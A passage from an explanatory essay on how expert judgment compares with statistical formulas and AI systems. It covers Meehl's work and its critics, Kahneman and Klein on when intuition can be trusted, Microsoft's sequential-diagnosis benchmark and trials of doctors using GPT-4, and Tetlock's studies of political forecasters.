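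Experts may also think their predictions have improved when they have only learned more about the case. In 1965 Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people a description of a real 29-year-old man, under the name Joseph Kidd. Eight were clinical psychologists, 18 were psychology graduate students and six were undergraduates. They read the case in four parts, covering Kidd's present life, childhood, school and college years, and time in the army and afterwards. After each part they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him and stated how confident they were in each answer. Each question had five options, so guessing would get 20% right.

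Average accuracy was 26% after the first part and 28% after the last, while average confidence rose from 33% to 53%. By the end, the readers expected to be right on about 13 questions and were right on seven. The test covered only one man's life, and a different case might have been easier to judge. But the extra pages made the readers much more confident and hardly any more accurate, so an expert's confidence after a long interview is poor evidence that the interview helped.

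## Were the comparisons with formulas fair to the experts?

Meehl's 1954 book alarmed many clinicians, who raised objections to it for decades. Grove and Meehl answered 17 of these objections in 1996. They thought most were confused but took a few seriously, including the objection that a formula leaves out rare facts that can matter a great deal.

### Did the studies test the wrong skill?

Robert Holt, an American psychologist, argued in 1958 and 1970 that most of the studies had tested "naive" clinical prediction, in which clinicians had to guess an outcome they had not studied from facts they had not chosen. Goldberg's psychologists, for instance, never met the patients they rated.

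Holt wanted researchers to test "sophisticated" clinical prediction. Clinicians using this method first study what the outcome depends on, try out their methods on a pilot group and check them on new cases, but they still make the final judgement themselves. He reported that judges assessing trainee psychiatrists did better when they worked this way. He also complained that clinicians got no credit in the comparisons for choosing which facts to collect and rating them, though the formulas depended on that work.

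His second complaint is largely right, and Dawes, who favored formulas, made a similar point about what experts contribute. Sometimes the expert's observations are the only difference between the two methods. Dawes and colleagues mention a 1989 study in which doctors who had seen the patients made better diagnoses than a formula, perhaps because they noticed something during the examination that was not among the formula's inputs.

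This leaves the last step, combining the facts. Holt's trainee study compared careful clinicians with careless ones, so it could not show that careful clinicians combine facts better than an equation that includes their own ratings. In *In defense of clinical judgment … and mechanical prediction*, Dana and Thomas (2006) accept that experts' knowledge makes for good prediction models, but still find that combining the experts' judgements by rule works better than an overall impression.

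The complaint about unfamiliar tasks applies to only some of the studies. Sarbin's counselors and the Pennsylvania parole interviewers were doing their ordinary jobs. In a 1976 study, bank loan officers read financial information on 60 firms and predicted which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. They were right 74% of the time, and a statistical method was right 82% of the time. The task was close to their daily work, although the share of failing firms was much higher than most banks would see among their borrowers.

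If unfamiliarity with a task explained the clinicians' results, those with more experience of it should have come closer to the formula's accuracy. In the meta-analysis of 136 studies, neither experience nor years of training made much difference.

Clinicians also told Grove and Meehl that the average clinician might lose to a formula but that they themselves would not. Suppose that in 20 studies of five clinicians each, one or two of the 100 clinicians beat the formula. A clinician who has never kept a record of his predictions has no good reason to think he is one of them.

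### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known objection to formulas. In his example, a sociologist's equation gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the movies on Friday night. Nobody would keep that estimate after learning that the professor had broken his leg and was in a hip cast. The equation omits broken legs because they are rare, but there are many kinds of rare facts, and together they may affect a good number of cases.

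Grove and Meehl reply with arithmetic. Suppose a clinician and a formula each predict whether 1,000 patients will return to hospital within a year, and they agree about 800 of them. For each of the other 200, exactly one of them is right, since there are only two possible answers. If the clinician were right about more than 100 of the 200, he would beat the formula overall. Clinicians hardly ever beat the formula overall, so they must usually be wrong in at least half of their disagreements with it.

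Grove and Meehl saw a gap in this argument. Clinicians may disagree with a formula because they have spotted a broken leg, but they may also be tired or give a fact too much weight. Suppose that 20 of the 200 disagreements are broken legs, and the clinician is right in 16 of them. The other 180 come from tiredness or misjudged weight, and he is right in 70. He is then right about 86 of the 200 patients and the formula about 114. Someone who followed the formula except in the 20 broken-leg cases would be right about 126. If the clinician ignored the broken legs but kept disagreeing with the formula in the other 180 cases, he would do worse than before.

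They therefore advised clinicians to override a formula only rarely and for very clear reasons. They knew of no study that had tested this policy.

Other experiments have tested what happens when people may freely override a formula. Goldberg gave experts a simple rule that was about 70% accurate at separating psychosis from neurosis, and their judgements were still less accurate than the rule. The baseball experiment in the last section copied this design. Goldberg's experts saw only test scores, so they could not have learned of an exceptional fact like a broken leg. The baseball experts had a better chance of beating the rule, because some of them may have remembered who won the award, but they still did worse.

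A broken leg is also an unusually good reason to override a formula, because anyone can see the cast and everyone agrees on what it prevents. A parole officer's feeling that a prisoner has changed is much less certain, and so is its link to the prisoner's later conduct.

### Using both

Someone who uses both a formula and their own judgment still has to choose between them when they disagree. Grove and Meehl make this point in reply to the many practitioners who say there is nothing to argue about because they use both methods. In their example, an equation predicts that a dental school applicant named Jones will do well, and the dean's committee predicts that he will do poorly. The school can't both admit him and reject him, so it has to decide which prediction to follow.

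This is true of the decision but not of the prediction, because the school could average the two. Suppose the committee's ratings and the equation each have a correlation of 0.40 with students' later grades, and a correlation of 0.50 with each other. Their average would have a correlation of 0.80 / √3, or 0.46, with the grades. The average is more accurate because the ratings and the equation each contain information that the other lacks. In a 1990 business study, Blattberg and Hoch recommended "50% model and 50% manager" because the managers knew things that were not in the model.

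Averaging is a fixed rule, though, so it counts as mechanical prediction in Meehl's sense, with the committee's opinion as one more input to the formula. Practitioners who say they use both usually mean that they look at the formula's prediction and then decide for themselves, which did badly in the experiments on overriding.

### Statistics and the individual

Another objection is that statistics describe groups, while a doctor treats one person. Grove and Meehl ask the reader to imagine a patient whose doctor recommends a risky operation. The patient asks how often it works and how many people die from it. Few patients would accept the doctor's reply that they are unique and shouldn't want to be a mere statistic.

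They also imagine a dictator who forces a prisoner to play Russian roulette once. The prisoner can choose a revolver with one live round and five empty chambers, or one with five live rounds and one empty chamber. He will play only once, so there is no group to average over, but he would be foolish to think his choice made no difference.

The objection raises a real problem, because each person belongs to many groups with different base rates. Meehl used himself as an example. As a white man of 75, he had a certain chance of dying within a year. His damaged heart valve raised it, his five-mile daily walk lowered it, and his thickened heart muscle raised it again. Each figure is correct for its own group. Ten yes/no facts are enough to divide people into 1,024 groups. A narrower group resembles the person more closely, but its death rate is less reliable because it has fewer people in it.

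No formula determines which facts should define the group, and an expert's knowledge is useful in choosing them. But this is no reason to prefer an estimate made in the head, because a clinician who says a patient will probably recover is also relying on some group of earlier patients, usually without saying which. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), an article on Meehl's work with the same title as his book, concludes that nobody had significantly improved on his defense of this point since 1954.

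### When intuition deserves trust

These replies do not explain why some experts are plainly very good. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his research on errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who had studied the successes of expert intuition for much of his career, spent several years trying to settle their differences. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they report that they agreed about most things.

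Each had started with a different kind of expert. Klein had studied the commanders of firefighting companies, who usually thought of only one plan, imagined how it would work and then carried it out or adjusted it. Other researchers in his field had interviewed nurses who could tell that a premature baby was developing an infection before the blood tests showed it. At first the nurses could not say how they knew, but the researchers asked about particular cases and identified the signs. Some were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults.

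As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt that he knew each candidate and could tell how well they would do. Reports from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, but he still felt just as certain about the next candidates.

Kahneman and Klein concluded that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, and that people can acquire it only under two conditions. The situation must contain reliable signs of what will happen, and the expert must have enough practice to learn them, with prompt and clear feedback. Buildings usually give some warning before they collapse, and a fire commander soon finds out whether he was right. Public signs that a share will rise are unlikely to last, because buyers who noticed them would push up the price.

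They drew on a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who had sorted occupations by whether experienced people did well at them.

| Evidence on experienced professionals | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Good performance | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor performance | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
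| Good at some tasks and poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

Most of the occupations in Meehl's literature are in the second row. An admissions officer waits years to learn how a student turned out, while a grain inspector can check a sample the same day. The third row may be the most realistic. Kahneman and Klein think most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, and have trouble telling which is which. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid bills but poor at noticing fraud.

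People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. An early twentieth-century physician often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He was usually right because he was infecting them himself, by examining their tongues with his fingers without washing his hands between patients.

Kahneman and Klein expect formulas to beat people clearly in two situations. When the signs are weak, a formula finds them more easily and uses them consistently. When the signs are nearly perfect, as on an automatic airport train, people fail because their attention occasionally lapses. Between these extremes, an experienced person may do as well as a formula or better. They also think it unfair to treat Meehl's studies as proof that experts are stupid. None of the studies showed clinicians missing a strong sign that the formula used.

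This account fits the evidence well, but it has two weaknesses. Researchers in Klein's field usually identify experts by asking the experts' colleagues, so their evidence that fire commanders are skilled is not an audit like Cowles's. It is also hard to judge how predictable a situation is without seeing whether anyone can predict it. In Pennsylvania, an equation using three facts predicted parole outcomes slightly better than chance, so there were signs that the interviewers had not learned. The interviewers' ratings predicted nothing, and without the equation, parole outcomes might have seemed unpredictable.

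### Why practice changed slowly

By 1996, researchers had been comparing expert judgment with formulas for almost 70 years. Grove and Meehl thought that only a minority of practitioners accepted the results, and they suggested six reasons why.

- Professionals fear for their jobs. If two social workers with a formula could replace 20 who write reports for judges, the other 18 have cause for concern.
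- Professionals' self-respect depends on their skill. Senior partners in a law firm would be unhappy to learn that paralegals could predict a court's rulings equally well, even if their own jobs were safe.
- Clinicians are attached to their theories, and a table that predicts well without any theory makes the theories look useless.
- Many people think that formulas dehumanize patients.
- Many people dislike the idea of a computer outdoing a person at any mental task.
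- Clinical training puts little emphasis on scientific evidence, and many practitioners had never heard of the controversy. Grove and Meehl thought this was probably the most important reason.

They offered no survey of practitioners to support the list, and they were arguing one side. Some evidence supports their answer to the fourth reason. At Oregon, the psychology department told applicants the formula it used for screening and the chances of admission at each score, so that people with no chance could save themselves the effort and the fee. Applicants learned more from this than from a committee that didn't explain its decisions, though some critics called it dehumanizing.

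Some practitioners had better reasons for hesitating. Many had no formula for the decisions they faced, and a formula from elsewhere might not suit their patients. Grove and Meehl reply that a formula that is 20% more accurate than clinicians in several places could lose half of that advantage in a new clinic and still be more accurate. They admit that nobody knew how quickly a formula goes out of date. Formulas also sometimes cost more than clinicians. A computerized interpretation of one personality test cost about $30, while a psychologist earning $30 an hour could read the same profile in 10 to 40 minutes, for $5 to $20.

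Kahneman and Klein say a formula needs the right facts, a measurable outcome, many similar past cases, enough decisions to justify the cost, and fairly stable conditions. Consumer lending meets all of these requirements, and lenders have largely replaced loan officers' judgement with formulas. A psychotherapist deciding what to say next meets almost none of them. This suggests that the cost and difficulty of building formulas explain some of the delay in adopting them that Grove and Meehl attributed to attitudes.

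### Microsoft's diagnostic test

In the studies Meehl reviewed, the human usually had more information than the formula. But when researchers compare doctors with AI systems, the conditions can favor the AI.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The person or program making the diagnosis starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A language model with access to the full case file responds. If the published case doesn't include a test, the model makes up a plausible result, because a missing result could be a clue. Another language model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, with 4 or 5 counted as correct. The researchers also added up the price of the tests.

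Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, instructs a single language model to play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one objects to wasteful spending and one checks the panel's work. The researchers mostly ran it on OpenAI's o3 model and compared it with 21 practicing doctors.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
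|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

In one case, a patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel asked the patient about hand sanitizer, confirmed the answer with a blood test, and spent $795.

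The doctors had a median of 12 years' experience, but the researchers told them not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. They did this because the cases are online and a search could have turned up the answers. However, doctors normally look things up, and a language model has absorbed an enormous amount of medical text in training. The ban therefore denied the doctors their usual references, while the model could still draw on that text. Letting the doctors use textbooks on an offline computer would have been a fairer compromise.

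All 21 doctors were generalists, 17 of them in primary care. In practice they would have referred many of these patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues ask whether the right comparison is with one doctor or with a hospital team. The researchers set no time limit but asked the doctors to finish as many cases as they could, and the doctors averaged under 12 minutes per case.

Other features of the test matter less than they seem to. The table scores the doctors on only the 56 most recent cases and the AI systems on all 304, but the AI systems generally did better on those 56 than on the full set. Most of the 56 appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorization is unlikely to explain the scores. The model that graded the diagnoses, o3, also powered the winning system, but when doctors regraded 112 of the diagnoses, they disagreed with o3 on five and thought its grading too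 strict on four of those.

The restrictions probably account for only part of the gap. The best doctor got 41% right, below GPT-4o's score, and the average doctor was 60 points behind MAI-DxO. The results are strong evidence that these systems diagnose hard published cases much better than a generalist working from memory.

The results from Nori and colleagues are weak evidence about an ordinary clinic, because every patient in the test had a serious or puzzling disease. Nori and colleagues say they could not measure false alarms because the test included no healthy patients. Finley's tornado table would be similar if it had kept the 51 occasions with a tornado and dropped the 2,752 without one. A system that suspected a rare disease in everyone could do well on such a test, but in a clinic it would send healthy people for expensive scans.

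### Doctors working with AI

A hospital is more likely to give its doctors an AI system than to replace them with one, so it needs to know how the two perform together. Researchers can find out by randomly choosing which doctors get the AI and letting the others use their normal references.

Ethan Goh and colleagues ran this kind of test with 50 doctors in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). Doctors who could use GPT-4 as well as their usual sources had a median score of 76% on written diagnostic cases. Doctors with only their usual sources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Much like Goldberg's experts with their rule, the doctors gained almost nothing from using a tool that did better on its own.

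In a 2025 trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues gave 92 doctors cases about managing a patient, where there is often no single right answer. This time the doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and spent about two minutes longer per case. They did about as well as GPT-4 alone, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a difference of several points either way. Both trials used written cases and a model that newer ones have overtaken, so the size of the gains may be out of date.

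*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The losses came mainly in tasks that required a decision, and results were better in tasks that involved creating content.

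We would expect this from the broken-leg example. A person working with a more accurate system helps only if they are right more often than the system in the cases where they overrule it. A person who is more accurate than the system can usually tell when to ignore it.

People can also trust a machine too much. Kahneman and Klein warn of "automation bias", the tendency to become passive and less watchful when a machine is in charge. A doctor who accepts every suggestion from an AI will not catch its mistakes. Researchers could measure both errors in one trial by including cases that the AI gets wrong, then counting how often doctors overrule it when it is wrong and when it is right.

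## How well did political experts predict?

Political experts work under the conditions that Kahneman and Klein thought worst for learning. They may wait years for an outcome, and when it comes they can argue about whether it proved them wrong. Philip Tetlock began testing such experts' predictions in 1984 at the University of California, Berkeley. He finished in 2003 and reported the results in a 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*.

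Tetlock writes in *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* that his 284 experts included government officials, professors and journalists, and that their politics ranged from Marxist to libertarian. Jason Collins adds in his blog review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, that they typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience in their field.

Tetlock puts the total at 28,000 predictions, but many accounts give 82,361. The larger number is probably a count of individual probabilities. According to *the dismal performance* (2010), the experts rated several possible outcomes for each question. Most questions had three possible outcomes, and 82,361 divided by three is about 27,450, close to Tetlock's figure. A writer in the Journal of Accountancy mistook 82,361 for the number of questions. Each expert gave about 100 answers on average.

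### Scoring one question

In his New Yorker review of the book, quoted in *Experts make bad predictions* (2006), Louis Menand explains that most questions offered three possible futures, in which things stayed as they were or there was more or less of something, such as economic growth. Collins gives the example of GDP growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert rated each outcome from 0 to 10, and the three ratings were supposed to add up to 10.

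Suppose an expert thinks the economy is about to speed up and gives ratings of 2, 3 and 5, meaning 20%, 30% and 50%. Growth is then 2.5%, so the middle outcome happens. The table scores these invented ratings by Brier's method and compares them with those of a forecaster who gives each outcome a one-third chance.

| GDP growth | Expert's probability | Happened? | Expert's squared error | Rival's squared error |
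|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.75% | 20% | No | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 1.75% to 3.25% | 30% | Yes | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Above 3.25% | 50% | No | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| **Total** | | | **0.78** | **0.67** |

The expert loses this question, but one question can't show whether his probabilities are well calibrated, so Tetlock had to pool many ratings. The GDP question adds one rating to each of the expert's 20%, 30% and 50% groups. Suppose he answers 100 questions using the same three numbers each time, and the outcomes he rates at 20% happen 25% of the time, those at 30% happen 35% of the time, and those at 50% happen 40% of the time.

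Allan Murphy, the meteorologist who reconstructed the Finley dispute, published a way in 1973 to split a Brier score into calibration and discrimination:

Calibration error = (1/N) × Σ nₖ (fₖ − xₖ)²

Discrimination = (1/N) × Σ nₖ (xₖ − x)²

Here nₖ is the number of ratings in pile k, fₖ is the stated probability, xₖ is the share of those outcomes that happened, and x is the share of all outcomes that happened, which is one-third. The expert's calibration error is (0.05² + 0.05² + 0.10²) / 3, or 0.0050. His discrimination is (0.083² + 0.017² + 0.067²) / 3, or 0.0039. His average Brier score is x(1 − x) plus the calibration error minus the discrimination, or 0.2233.

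The rival who always says one-third is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one outcome in three happens, but he has no discrimination. His score is 0.2222, slightly better than the expert's. Like Anna in the earlier example, the expert can tell more likely outcomes from less likely ones but exaggerates the differences. If he had said 25%, 35% and 40%, he would have scored 0.2183 and beaten the rival.

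Political experts also gave extreme probabilities too often. According to a review of *Superforecasting*, a later book by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, about 15% of the events that experts gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of the events they called sure things did not.

### The experts' rivals

Tetlock compared the experts with several baselines. The table shows how the average expert did against each.

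| Baseline | How it predicts | The average expert |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities (the "chimp") | Gives each outcome one-third | Slightly better |
| Base rates | Uses how often each outcome happens in comparable cases | Had trouble beating it |
| Recent trend | Predicts more of the same | Usually slightly worse |
| Statistical models | Use equations fitted to past data | Much worse |
| Professionals from other fields | Judge informally, as the expert does | About the same |
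| Berkeley undergraduates | Judge informally, with little knowledge | Much better |

Tetlock compared the first baseline, which gives each of three answers a one-third probability, to a chimpanzee throwing darts. But a chimp that put 100% on whichever answer its dart hit would do much worse. It would be right a third of the time, and its total squared error would average 1.33 per question, compared with 0.67 for the baseline. Experts who "barely beat the chimp" therefore did better than someone who gave every answer equal probability, which is harder than beating a confident guesser.

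The statistical models were generalised autoregressive distributed lag models, which predict a figure from its own past values and those of related figures. For example, one might forecast next year's inflation from recent inflation and unemployment. These models need a long series of numbers, which exists for inflation but not for whether Quebec will leave Canada.

The experts lost to simple extrapolation largely because they expected too much change. LeCompte reports in a chapter-by-chapter summary of the book *Expert Political Judgment* that forecasters overestimated the probability of change and underestimated that of the status quo. Specialists did this more than professionals forecasting outside their own field. Finley's tornado warnings similarly lowered his accuracy.

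Being a specialist made little difference to accuracy. Tetlock recalled in *Edge Master Class 2015* that Kahneman had remarked in the late 1980s that the average political expert would struggle to beat an attentive reader of the New York Times. Tetlock came to much the same view. Menand quotes him in *Everybody's an Expert* as saying that forecasters reach diminishing returns to knowledge "disconcertingly quickly". However, his non-specialists were highly educated professionals, so the study doesn't show that anyone can forecast as well as an expert.

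### Hedgehogs and foxes

Tetlock found that how experts thought predicted their accuracy better than their qualifications, political views or access to secret information did. He borrowed two types from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin: hedgehogs, who explain most events by one big idea, and foxes, who combine many smaller ones.

Tetlock distinguished hedgehogs from foxes with a questionnaire that asked experts to place themselves on Berlin's scale and to say how much they agreed with statements about how they thought. Most people fall somewhere between the extremes. Gardner and Tetlock write in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011) that when explaining their forecasts, hedgehogs were more likely to use "moreover" and to call something certain or impossible, while foxes often used "however" and "maybe".

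Foxes were better than hedgehogs at both calibration and discrimination. As a group, they narrowly beat the chimp and sometimes the extrapolation rule, but did much worse than the statistical models. Hedgehogs did clearly worse than even the chimp, and their worst results were on long-term forecasts in their own field, where they knew most. LeCompte suggests that knowing more made them less flexible, and that their accuracy fell the further ahead they projected a fixed view of the world.

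These are correlations, since Tetlock could not assign experts to think like hedgehogs or foxes. Part of the foxes' advantage may be caution. Things usually stay much as they are, so a person who avoids extreme forecasts of change will score well even without understanding politics better.

According to Collins, the average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes'. The hedgehog average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the fox average beat about 70% of individual foxes. The errors of extreme optimists and extreme pessimists cancelled out in the hedgehog average.

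Foxes also changed their minds more when they were wrong. Tetlock asked experts in advance how likely an event was if their own view of the world was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then shows how far their confidence should move. Suppose an expert is 70% sure of her theory. She says a coup has a 20% chance if she is right and an 80% chance if her rivals are. The coup happens, so her confidence in her theory should fall to:

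(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 37%

LeCompte reports that after a wrong forecast, foxes shifted their confidence by 59% of the prescribed amount and hedgehogs by only 19%. In this example, a typical fox would end up about 50% sure and a typical hedgehog 64% sure. After a correct forecast, hedgehogs shifted by 80% of the prescribed amount and foxes by 60%.

Open-mindedness had a drawback too. Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up, and their probabilities for the possible answers added up to 100%, as they should. He then split the question into detailed scenarios that combined election results, referendum results and economic downturns. The probabilities now added up to 158% on average, and to 209% among foxes. Each scenario seemed plausible once someone had described it. When the foxes adjusted their numbers to add up to 100%, their new forecasts differed from their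 original ones, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level.

### Famous forecasters

Experts with the biggest media profiles tended to be less accurate than lesser-known ones. LeCompte also reports that the more prominent forecasters were more overconfident. Journalists may prefer guests who give bold, simple answers, which would favor hedgehogs, but fame may also encourage bolder claims. The study can't separate the two explanations.

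Well-known commentators have little reason to let anyone measure how well they predict. Tetlock says that when he and Gardner later invited some to enter a forecasting tournament, more than 90% declined. In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), Gardner and Tetlock explain why declining made sense. Readers follow a famous columnist because they think he has better foresight than they do. He would lose standing if he only matched his readers, and he is quite likely to do slightly worse than a simple rule.

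### Excuses

Tetlock went back to experts and asked about their failed forecasts. LeCompte lists seven defences they used. The examples here use an imaginary expert who predicted in 1992 that Quebec would leave Canada within five years.

| Defence | What the expert might say about Quebec |
|---|---|
| The test was unfair | "I meant that it would leave if the economy got worse." |
| An outside shock | "Nobody could have foreseen that event." |
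| Almost right | "The separatists lost the 1995 referendum by about one point." |
| Wrong timing | "It will leave, but later." |
| Unpredictable politics | "Nobody can forecast this sort of thing." |
| The right mistake | "It was safer to prepare for a break-up." |
| Bad luck | "Unlikely things sometimes happen." |

In the opening chapter (extracted on AbeBooks), Tetlock describes supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq using the same defences. Some still expected troops to find the weapons of mass destruction, and others said that overestimating Saddam Hussein had been the right mistake to make.

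Any of these defences may be true in a particular case. The Quebec referendum really was close. But experts used them selectively. Collins notes that they often called their own failures near misses, but almost none excused a rival's failed forecast for the same reason. Tetlock subtitled an earlier paper on the subject "I was not almost wrong but I was almost right". Hedgehogs used the defences more than foxes did.

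Tetlock also tested whether accepting the experts' excuses would change the results. To give credit for a near miss, an auditor can score the outcome as a number between 0 and 1. Suppose one expert gave Quebec an 80% chance of leaving Canada and another gave it 20%. Quebec stayed, so their squared errors are 0.64 and 0.04. If the auditor decides that Quebec came close to leaving and scores the outcome as 0.3, the errors become 0.25 and 0.01. The first expert's error falls a lot but is still larger. He catches up only if the auditor scores the outcome as at least 0.5, even though Quebec stayed.

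In Tetlock's data, credit for near misses helped hedgehogs more than foxes because hedgehogs had more misses, but only implausibly large amounts of credit closed the gap. Adjusting for the difficulty of the questions helped both groups. Tetlock also tried giving extra credit for correct forecasts of 0% or 100%. Hedgehogs made more of these forecasts but got too many of them wrong. Adjusting for the "right mistake", an error in the direction the forecaster considered less harmful, didn't close the gap either.

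### Caplan's objection

The economist Bryan Caplan admired Tetlock's book but thought Tetlock underrated experts. In *Tackling Tetlock* (2005), he pointed to a rule in the book's methodological appendix that questions should pass a "don't bother me too often with dumb questions" test. Caplan took "dumb" to mean dumb to a typical expert. If so, Tetlock had left out the questions on which experts agree, and had shown only that they were overconfident about controversial ones.

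In *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, a 2007 post about his review essay in the journal *Critical Review*, Caplan added that Tetlock had made the questions too easy for the chimp. Tetlock had divided the possible answers into reasonable ranges, so the chimp could never give an absurd one.

Adding silly answers to the GDP question would reverse the result. The chimp won with a total squared error of 0.67, against the expert's 0.78. If the question had seven more answers, such as the economy shrinking by 90% or growing a hundredfold, the chimp would have to give each of the ten answers 10%. Its error would rise to 0.9² + 9 × 0.1², or 0.90. The expert would give the silly answers no chance, so his error would stay at 0.78 and he would win without knowing any more about the economy.

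A narrow victory over the chimp is therefore weak evidence that experts know little. But Collins points out that extrapolation is the better baseline, and Caplan's argument defends experts much less well against it. A rule that predicts more of the same would also rule out a hundredfold rise in GDP, and it would get many of the easy questions right, since experts often agree that nothing dramatic will happen. Caplan's first point is stronger for knowledge that can't be extrapolated from a trend, such as what happens to prices when a government prints a great deal of money.

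Caplan also complained that Tetlock did too little to stop people from using the book against experts in general. The book's one major comparison of experts with ordinary people used Berkeley psychology students, an elite group by most standards, and they did worse than random guessing.

### The 2010 symposium

*Critical Review* held a symposium on the book in 2010. Some contributors shared Caplan's worry, and one argued that politicians seize on experts' most extreme views and ignore what experts agree on. Željka Buturovic drew the opposite lesson in *Putting political experts to the test*. She thought that if experts couldn't predict GDP growth within a broad range, they should not be running public policy.

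In *Judging Judgment*, Bueno de Mesquita (2010) argued that Tetlock's results should have surprised no one. He is a political scientist who forecasts with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what other people choose. In his view, experts know many facts, but nobody trains them to turn those facts into predictions. Tetlock chose experts for their knowledge of a subject, so he hardly tested people who apply a general theory with formal methods. That choice might also make hedgehogs look worse than they need to be.

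Bueno de Mesquita said that he and others had published hundreds of such forecasts before the outcomes were known, and that his models had generally beaten rivals in direct comparisons. But other models did better than his in a 2006 test on European Union decisions. He reported that his newer model then beat those, and that an even newer one by other researchers might beat his.

Tetlock replied in the same issue. The following year, he and Gardner answered Bueno de Mesquita and other critics in the Cato Unbound exchange. Bueno de Mesquita's method takes its inputs from experts on the country concerned, so they wanted to know how much the game theory added. A plain average of those experts' forecasts often beats 80% of them, so a model that does the same may be less impressive than it sounds. Tetlock and Gardner wanted an open competition with a neutral referee and scoring rules fixed in advance.

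The economist John Cochrane offered a different defence of hedgehogs. He thought their strength lay in conditional forecasts, which state what will follow if a government adopts a certain policy. Gardner and Tetlock agreed that this was worth testing but doubted that it would help. A government rarely adopts exactly the policy a forecaster had in mind, so the forecaster can nearly always say the condition was not met. They also saw no evidence that experts were better at predicting policy changes than anything else.

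They had more sympathy for the argument that hedgehogs are bold. When something surprising happens, some hedgehog has usually predicted it. But hedgehogs also raise many false alarms, and whether the occasional hit justifies them depends, as with Finley's tornado warnings, on how much harm each kind of error does.

### The popular version

Many reports of Tetlock's book overstated its results. The journalist Jonah Lehrer wrote that a dart-throwing chimp would have beaten the vast majority of professionals, and the World Bank's blog post *(Not) predicting the future* repeated Menand's line that experts are "poorer forecasters than dart-throwing monkeys". The average expert did slightly better than they would have by giving every outcome equal probability, and the experts Tetlock classed as foxes did better still.

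Tetlock and Gardner had themselves described the average expert as only a bit better than the chimp, so saying that experts did no better was a small exaggeration. Comparing experts with extrapolation is less flattering to them and less misleading, but it makes a less striking headline.

Conditions in the study may also have held the experts back. They filled in a long survey with no reward for accuracy and no public record of their scores, and they probably answered many questions without much thought. Tetlock's later tournaments tested whether training, teamwork and scorekeeping could improve forecasts. The questions in the main study also covered no more than about the next five years, so the results don't show whether anyone can predict further ahead.

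Tetlock had a little evidence on long-range forecasts. In 1988 and 1997 he asked small groups for forecasts up to 25 years ahead, which he could finally score in 2022. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for two subjects: which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and which would lose territory or change their borders. The forecasters were specialists in the subject or well-educated people from other fields.

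| Subject | Specialists' Brier score | Others' Brier score | Specialists' false alarms | Others' false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | 23% | 45% |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | 24% | 27% |

The false-alarm rate is the share of forecasts above 50% for events that did not happen. Specialists in nuclear weapons clearly beat both the other forecasters and the base rates, which the researchers had calculated with hindsight. Specialists in borders had no advantage. Neither "experts are no better than chance" nor "trust the experts" describes both results.

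The samples were very small. The 1988 group had 13 forecasters, four of them specialists. The 1997 group had 34, of whom 11 were specialists in nuclear weapons and nine in borders. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues had also deliberately chosen subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. The results show that some long-range forecasts can succeed, but not how often they do.

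To check how much the result depended on luck, the researchers also rescored the forecasts as if Iran had become a nuclear power. The specialists' advantage grew slightly because they had taken that possibility more seriously than the others had.

In 1997 the specialists gave a nuclear war within ten years a 5% chance on average, and the others gave it 13%. No war came, so the specialists scored better. If one had broken out by 2007, the others would have scored better, with a Brier score of 0.73 against the specialists' 0.85 (lower is better). Ten years without a nuclear war is only weak evidence for the specialists' view. It had a 95% chance if they were right and an 87% chance if the others were, which favors the specialists by a ratio of only about 1.1 to 1.

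## Are some people reliably better forecasters?

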